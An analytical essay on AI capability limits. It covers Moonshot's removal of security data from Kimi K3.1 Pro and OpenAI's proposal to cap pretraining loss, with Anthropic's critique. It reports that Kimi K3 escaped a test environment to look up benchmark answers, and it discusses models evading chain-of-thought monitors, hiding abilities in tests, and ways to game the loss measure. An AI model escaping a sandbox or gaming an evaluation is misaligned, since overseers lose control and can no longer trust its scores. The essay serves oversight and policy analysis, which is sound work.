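Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, responded more directly by changing the model. It found that its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was getting steadily better at hacking during training, although nobody had intended this. Moonshot traced the ability to security material in both the general training data and the practice tasks (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It removed that material from both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

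Moonshot then compared versions trained with and without the material on an internal test. For each task, a model received the source code of a program such as the Linux kernel, the compiled program, and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. It had three attempts to make the program run code the model chose. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the version trained with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version, trained without it, solved 81%. The earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, and DeepSeek's competing open model V4.1-Flash solved 85.7%.

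Moonshot had no fixed cut-off for the score. According to Maier, its stated principle was that a model with downloadable weights should not extend the frontier of hacking ability, and it said K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This baseline moves as closed models improve, which allowed Moonshot to publish a model that solved well over twice as many tasks as its predecessor.

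Removing training data is not necessarily gaming. Unlike a model trained to refuse, one that never saw the material may really have less of the ability. But the score may also have fallen partly by luck, because the test seems to be small. All four published scores match fractions of 21 (19, 18, 17 and 7 tasks), which suggests that the test has 21 tasks or a small multiple of that. If it has 21, the model solved two fewer tasks after the removal, and two equally good models would differ by at least that much about half the time. If it has 42, the model solved four fewer, and a gap that large would appear by chance a little over one time in four.

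Attackers can also try more than three times. If all the tasks were equally hard and each attempt were independent, the released model would solve 94% of them in five attempts, more than the other version solved in three. Some tasks are probably too hard for it regardless of the number of attempts, so the actual gain from extra attempts would be smaller. Moonshot could show how large it is by publishing both models' results for 10, 30 and 100 attempts. If the gap between the models closed, the removal would have made attacks slightly more expensive without preventing many of them.

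Showing that risk fell would take evidence from outside this test. Independent evaluators could give both versions tasks that Moonshot did not choose, such as breaking into a defended network or exploiting an undisclosed flaw. They would have to check how the model succeeded, because Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online, according to Constantin. Moonshot published the weights of the released model in November, so outsiders can now test it, but they can't reproduce the comparison without the version trained with the security material.

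A trial with people would be even more informative. Researchers could give one group of novices the released model, another the version with the security material and a third DeepSeek's model, then count how many real flaws each group exploited in a controlled setting. If the first two groups did equally well, removing the material would have lowered the score without reducing what an attacker could do. If the DeepSeek group did best, the removal might have done little to reduce overall risk even if it worked, since criminals could use DeepSeek's model instead.

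The hardest test for an open model is whether somebody can undo the change. Anyone who downloads K3.1 Pro can train it further on hacking material, much of which is public. Evaluators could do this themselves and record how much data, computing power and skill it takes to get from 81% back to 90.5%. If a small team could do it in a weekend for a few hundred dollars, the removal would protect only against people who don't retrain the model. If it took a large research group several months, the removal would be a real obstacle for most criminals. A developer has to run this test before it publishes the weights, because it can't recall them afterwards.

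## The proposal to limit AI by one measure of text prediction

Anthropic and Google DeepMind compared their models with thresholds after training. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a limit that would apply during training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that AI developers should compare their models by how well they predict text and base shared safety standards on the result.

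### Loss and perplexity

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code. Pachocki's measure applies to the model after pretraining, before reinforcement learning.

To calculate it, an evaluator gives the model text that it did not see in training and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. The *loss* is

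loss = average of −ln(probability of the actual next token)

Suppose a model gave the next four tokens in a text probabilities of 80%, 50%, 50% and 20%. The negative logarithms are 0.22, 0.69, 0.69 and 1.61, and their average is a loss of 0.80. *Perplexity* is the number e raised to the power of the loss, which is 2.24 here. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.24 equally likely tokens. Loss and perplexity determine each other, so limiting one also limits the other. Better models have lower losses, so limiting a model's ability means setting a minimum loss.

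According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI has tracked this score privately since at least 2019. Since GPT-3.5, the test text has been internal code that OpenAI keeps out of training. The table shows the main losses OpenAI published, as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The other two columns are calculated from these losses, assuming natural logarithms.

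| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| A model that began producing new mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

Pachocki argues for the measure on the grounds that surprising new abilities mostly come from better prediction. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) provided some earlier support for this in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They found that models of different sizes performed alike on various tasks if they had the same pretraining loss, provided they also shared training data, tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and architecture.

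### A limit that lifts when monitoring improves

In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki says developers should agree on how to test models with a loss of 0.68–0.70, and how to challenge the arguments that such models are safe, before anyone uses one. A loss in that range would trigger a review.

He also proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". These would act as a bright line that developers commit not to cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His example of such a milestone is a successor to *chain-of-thought monitoring*, in which people or programs read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

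A limit on training settles some release decisions in advance, because a company can't release a model it hasn't trained. It also covers the period before a release, when a company may already be using the model to build the next one. But a company would need separate rules for releasing models that stay within the limit, because the loss doesn't depend on a model's safeguards or on who gets access to it.

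In an essay on 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on successive limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web covered the essay that month in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Altman and Brockman suggested using Pachocki's measure, but appear to have named no value for the first limit. Pachocki's 0.68–0.70 is a forecast of when new abilities will arrive, not a proposed limit. So far the proposal has a measurement and an action, but the number and the milestone are still to be agreed.

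### Why supporters prefer loss to compute

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes two members of METR's staff on using perplexity to limit AI. Ajeya Cotra called it "a natural metric to track and create limits around" in many possible schemes for slowing AI development. Tenobrus, speaking personally, was unsure that it was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than compute, because much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

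A company that finds a better training method can lower its model's loss without using more operations, which is already a problem for compute thresholds. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. By that count, these models, some of which advanced the frontier, would fall below the compute threshold in Californian and New York law.

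Loss also has some advantages over capability tests. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that loss has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Each token in the test text provides a data point, so an evaluator can collect far more data than from ten attempts at a simulated network attack. A company can watch the loss fall during training and stop before it crosses a limit. A raw pretrained model only predicts text, so it should have less opportunity than a finished AI agent to recognise a test and behave differently.

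Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, accepts part of this case in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December. He calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He welcomed OpenAI's figures and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return. But he sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss: the measure leaves out what models gain from reinforcement learning, companies can change it without changing what a model can do, and a cap would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

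### Models with the same loss and different abilities

Kaplan compared losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
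| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 22 points on the index, although their losses are almost equal. A rule against losses below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. From the first release in June 2024 to the last in February 2025, Anthropic gained about 15 points a year with almost no improvement in loss, close to the 16.4 points that Anterola and colleagues treated as its normal rate. A cap on loss would hardly have slowed the company during those eight months.

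The measure would have worked badly at OpenAI for even longer. Mowshowitz observes that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because nearly all the progress came from later stages of training. Loss began to fall quickly again with GPT-5.3, so a cap would restrict OpenAI much more now than it would have in 2024. Loss may track capability well for a year or two, then stop doing so when companies find another way to improve their models.

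These figures are strong evidence against using loss to measure overall ability, but weaker evidence against using it to measure how hard a model is to monitor, which is closer to what Pachocki wants the limit to address. In the September essay *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) warns that chain-of-thought monitoring is becoming less reliable, partly because better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they don't write out any reasoning. A monitor can read the reasoning that made o3 more capable than GPT-4o, but it can't read what a model works out silently. If silent ability is the danger, a limit that stops GPT-4.5 before o3 might be right.

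But Pachocki also gives two reasons that have less to do with pretraining. Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they now mix it with messages to people, other AI systems and tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to separate the supervised output from the reasoning they want to leave alone. One model could therefore be much harder to monitor than another with the same loss. Kaplan's capability scores wouldn't capture this difference, because they measure how well a model does a task and not how much of its thinking is visible.

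### How much a cap would slow progress

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how fast models keep improving when pretraining loss stays the same. The study used 19 models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, that write out reasoning before they answer. Their sizes ranged from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov measured each base model's loss on text published after all the models' training data ended, adjusted for the different tokenizers, and fitted a formula of this form:

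capability score = constant + a × loss + b × release date

The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in the scores. The value of b is 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0, so of two models with equal loss, the one released a year later tends to score about 7 points higher. The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, and b is equal to 52% of that improvement, with an interval from 35% to 75%.

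If a cap on loss had the same effect on the leading companies, they would need about 23 months to make a year's normal progress, with an interval of 16 to 34 months. Ivanov concludes that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, although at 34 months the speed would be about 35% of normal. Ivanov adds that such a slowdown might still be better than doing nothing, and might even be the right amount.

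The estimate compares open models only with other open models. Epoch AI's trend for the overall frontier is 16.6 points a year, and 6.9 is 42% of that, but the two figures cover different groups of models, which may improve in different ways. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models, especially if a cap makes later training the only way to improve. Companies would then spend more on later training, and progress could be faster than estimated. Progress could also be slower than estimated, because open developers can train on the outputs of closed models. Some of their gains at a fixed loss may therefore come from closed models with lower losses, and a cap that bound everyone would gradually remove that source of progress.

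Nineteen models are also a small sample. The estimate changes more when Ivanov uses models from only one company, though 52% stays within the margin of error. The figures for Claude Sonnet suggest that the share at a single company can be much higher than half for a while.

### Moving the work to reinforcement learning

Kaplan objects to a cap on pretraining, the first stage of training, both because it would miss progress and because companies would put more effort into the second stage, which he thinks may be more dangerous. A model rewarded for results can learn to earn those rewards in ways its developer did not intend. Anthropic uses thousands of *environments*, sets of practice tasks with a way of scoring them. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), another Chinese report on the post, says Anthropic has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

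Kaplan himself calls the evidence preliminary and circumstantial, according to oaoage. It also doesn't show that a given gain in ability is riskier when it comes from reinforcement learning than from pretraining. Pachocki sees a danger in pretraining too, because its gains show up least in a model's written reasoning. A company deciding which stage to restrict would want to compare two models of equal ability, one with more pretraining and the other with more reinforcement learning, to see which misbehaved more and which misbehaviour its monitors missed. A cap on loss would make this comparison more urgent, because it would change the mix of pretraining and reinforcement learning for everyone at once.

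A cap also leaves companies free to study better training methods while they wait. Lorica highlights this problem from Anthropic's response. If efficiency triples every year, as in Anthropic's earlier illustration, the same hardware would be nine times as effective after a two-year wait, and the first model trained after the limit lifted could be a very large step. Zach Stein-Perlman makes a similar point in a comment on Davidmanheim's post, and would rather cap compute or require a delay before deployment. A compute cap would also allow this research, but it would still limit how much hardware a company could use with the new methods.

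### Comparing one company's loss with another's

Kaplan points out that Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own code, so only the slopes of their curves are directly comparable, not the loss values. Even on the same text, equally capable models could score differently. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers the average loss per token.

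Suppose two companies' models predict a passage of 1,000 characters equally well, each with a total loss of 240. If one company's tokenizer splits the passage into 250 tokens, its model has a loss of 0.96 per token. If the other's splits it into 320, its model has a loss of 0.75 per token. A rule against losses below 0.80 per token would stop the second company but not the first. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead gives 0.24 for both models.

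Several OpenAI employees replied that the adjustment was easy and that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal. Davidmanheim objects that a company should not have to explain why the unadjusted number is unfair to its own models. Small errors also matter, because Pachocki's range is only 0.02 wide. A tokenizer that produced 5% more tokens from the same text would turn a loss of 0.70 into 0.67, which is below the range.

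OpenAI's curve may have a problem of this kind. The company changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published values don't correct for the change. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its sample of unseen text is small. Another criticism is that newer models train on more code, so they may improve faster on a code test than in general. This is less worrying because Ivanov found that the estimate for open models changed little whether it was based on code, web pages or a mixture of other text.

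The study also shows how a fair comparison might work. An evaluator could collect new text that none of the companies has trained on, run it through every company's base model, and divide each model's total prediction error by the number of characters. Ivanov could do something similar because anyone can download the models in the study. For closed models, companies would have to give an outside evaluator access to base models that they normally keep private. The evaluator would also have to keep the text secret or replace it regularly.

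### Raising the loss on purpose

To stay within the limit, a company would have to make its model look worse at predicting text. Kaplan thinks it could do this with almost no downside by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity because it gives some tokens a probability of zero, but it could still have any level of capability.

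A less obvious trick is to mix the model's predictions with random guesses. If the company gives the model a weight of 90% and spreads the other 10% evenly over all possible tokens, the loss rises by about 0.1 (−ln 0.9), for example from 0.70 to 0.80. The most likely token stays the same, so a program that always chooses it will write exactly the same text. The company can reverse the change at any time.

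An auditor with access to the model should be able to detect something this crude. It would be harder to object to a company that left most code out of pretraining and taught it in a later stage, because the company could have a legitimate reason for doing so. Its base model would do badly on a test made of code, but its finished model might program as well as if it had learned code in pretraining.

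Stein-Perlman considers the measure very easy to game. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage on a known set of text would be trivial, but thinks most plausible alternatives are even easier to game. Loss has a protection that many safety tests lack, because researchers need an accurate figure to plan their next training run. A company that reported a worse loss than it measured would have to keep a second, accurate set of figures, which someone with access to its research records might find.

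The proposed limit can protect people only if someone is allowed to check compliance. The Rupture Brief reports that neither of OpenAI's November essays mentions outside checks, while Kaplan's post discusses evaluators who work inside the companies. Pachocki's September essay did suggest that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce shared safety standards.

### Where the first limit should go

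Nobody yet has a good way to decide where to set the limit. OpenAI learned that new mathematics appeared at a loss of about 0.76 only by training the model. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, says in Mowshowitz's collection of responses that nobody on Earth predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki writes of the 0.68–0.70 range, "I don't know what those capabilities will be", and adds that developers may not be testing for them today.

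That uncertainty is also an argument for a general measure. A developer can test for skill at hacking or virology only if it has thought of those dangers, but an improvement in prediction could be a warning of abilities that nobody has listed. Developers can't tell from that warning how much danger a further fall of 0.05 would bring, though, so they can't derive the limit from an acceptable level of harm.

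It would be more practical to base the limit on how well monitors catch misbehaviour. Suppose a company planted 100 examples of misbehaviour in the work of each of three models, and its monitors caught 95 for the model with a loss of 0.80, 85 for the one at 0.76 and 60 for the one at 0.72. If developers had agreed that monitors must catch at least 80, the limit would fall between 0.76 and 0.72. These figures are invented, but companies could run the experiment on models they already have. They would need to repeat it as they changed their reinforcement learning, since that also affects what monitors can detect.

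A company with these results could also use the detection rate itself as the threshold for going further. Loss would still be useful as an early warning, because the company can measure it before the model is ready for a full monitoring test.

The same experiment would make the condition for lifting the limit more precise. "A successor to chain-of-thought monitors" could describe almost any new monitoring tool, and the companies waiting to continue would have a strong interest in accepting one. A requirement that the new tool catch at least 95 of 100 planted examples of misbehaviour, chosen by outsiders, would be harder to interpret loosely. A tool that met it might still miss misbehaviour unlike the examples. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that it is safe to resume. Without such evidence, companies would have to choose between waiting indefinitely and accepting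 weaker evidence.

### Kaplan's alternative

Kaplan would keep tracking loss but add three other measures: the model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He wants to use them to avoid *recursive self-improvement* (AI systems building better AI systems) without human oversight. Anthropic also plans to share data with OpenAI and other companies, and to keep working with the outside evaluators who audit it.

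Each addition measures something that loss does not. A test of the finished model would have shown the difference between GPT-4o and o3. A test of evading monitors is closer to the danger that Pachocki describes, and the speed of AI research is closest to the danger that worries Kaplan. But measures closer to the danger are also harder to take. For example, METR's estimate of the speed-up inside Anthropic had a much wider margin of error than a company would accept when measuring loss. A model that can evade monitors might also hide that ability in a test.

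Using several measures also requires a rule for when they disagree. If developers had to stop at a loss below 0.89 *or* a capability score above 145, GPT-4.5 would have crossed the first threshold and o3 the second. GPT-4o and o1 would have crossed neither. If developers had to stop only when a model crossed both thresholds, none of the four would have triggered the rule. That rule would have had the same flaw as the chip rule that Nvidia avoided.

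Kaplan thinks these measures could support a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei suggests that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. A combination of loss and later test scores could determine which models are "much stronger". A mistake would do less harm than under Pachocki's limit. Wrongly classing a model as much stronger would delay the company's research by two or three months, whereas a limit set at the wrong level could stop progress for years or fail to stop it at all.
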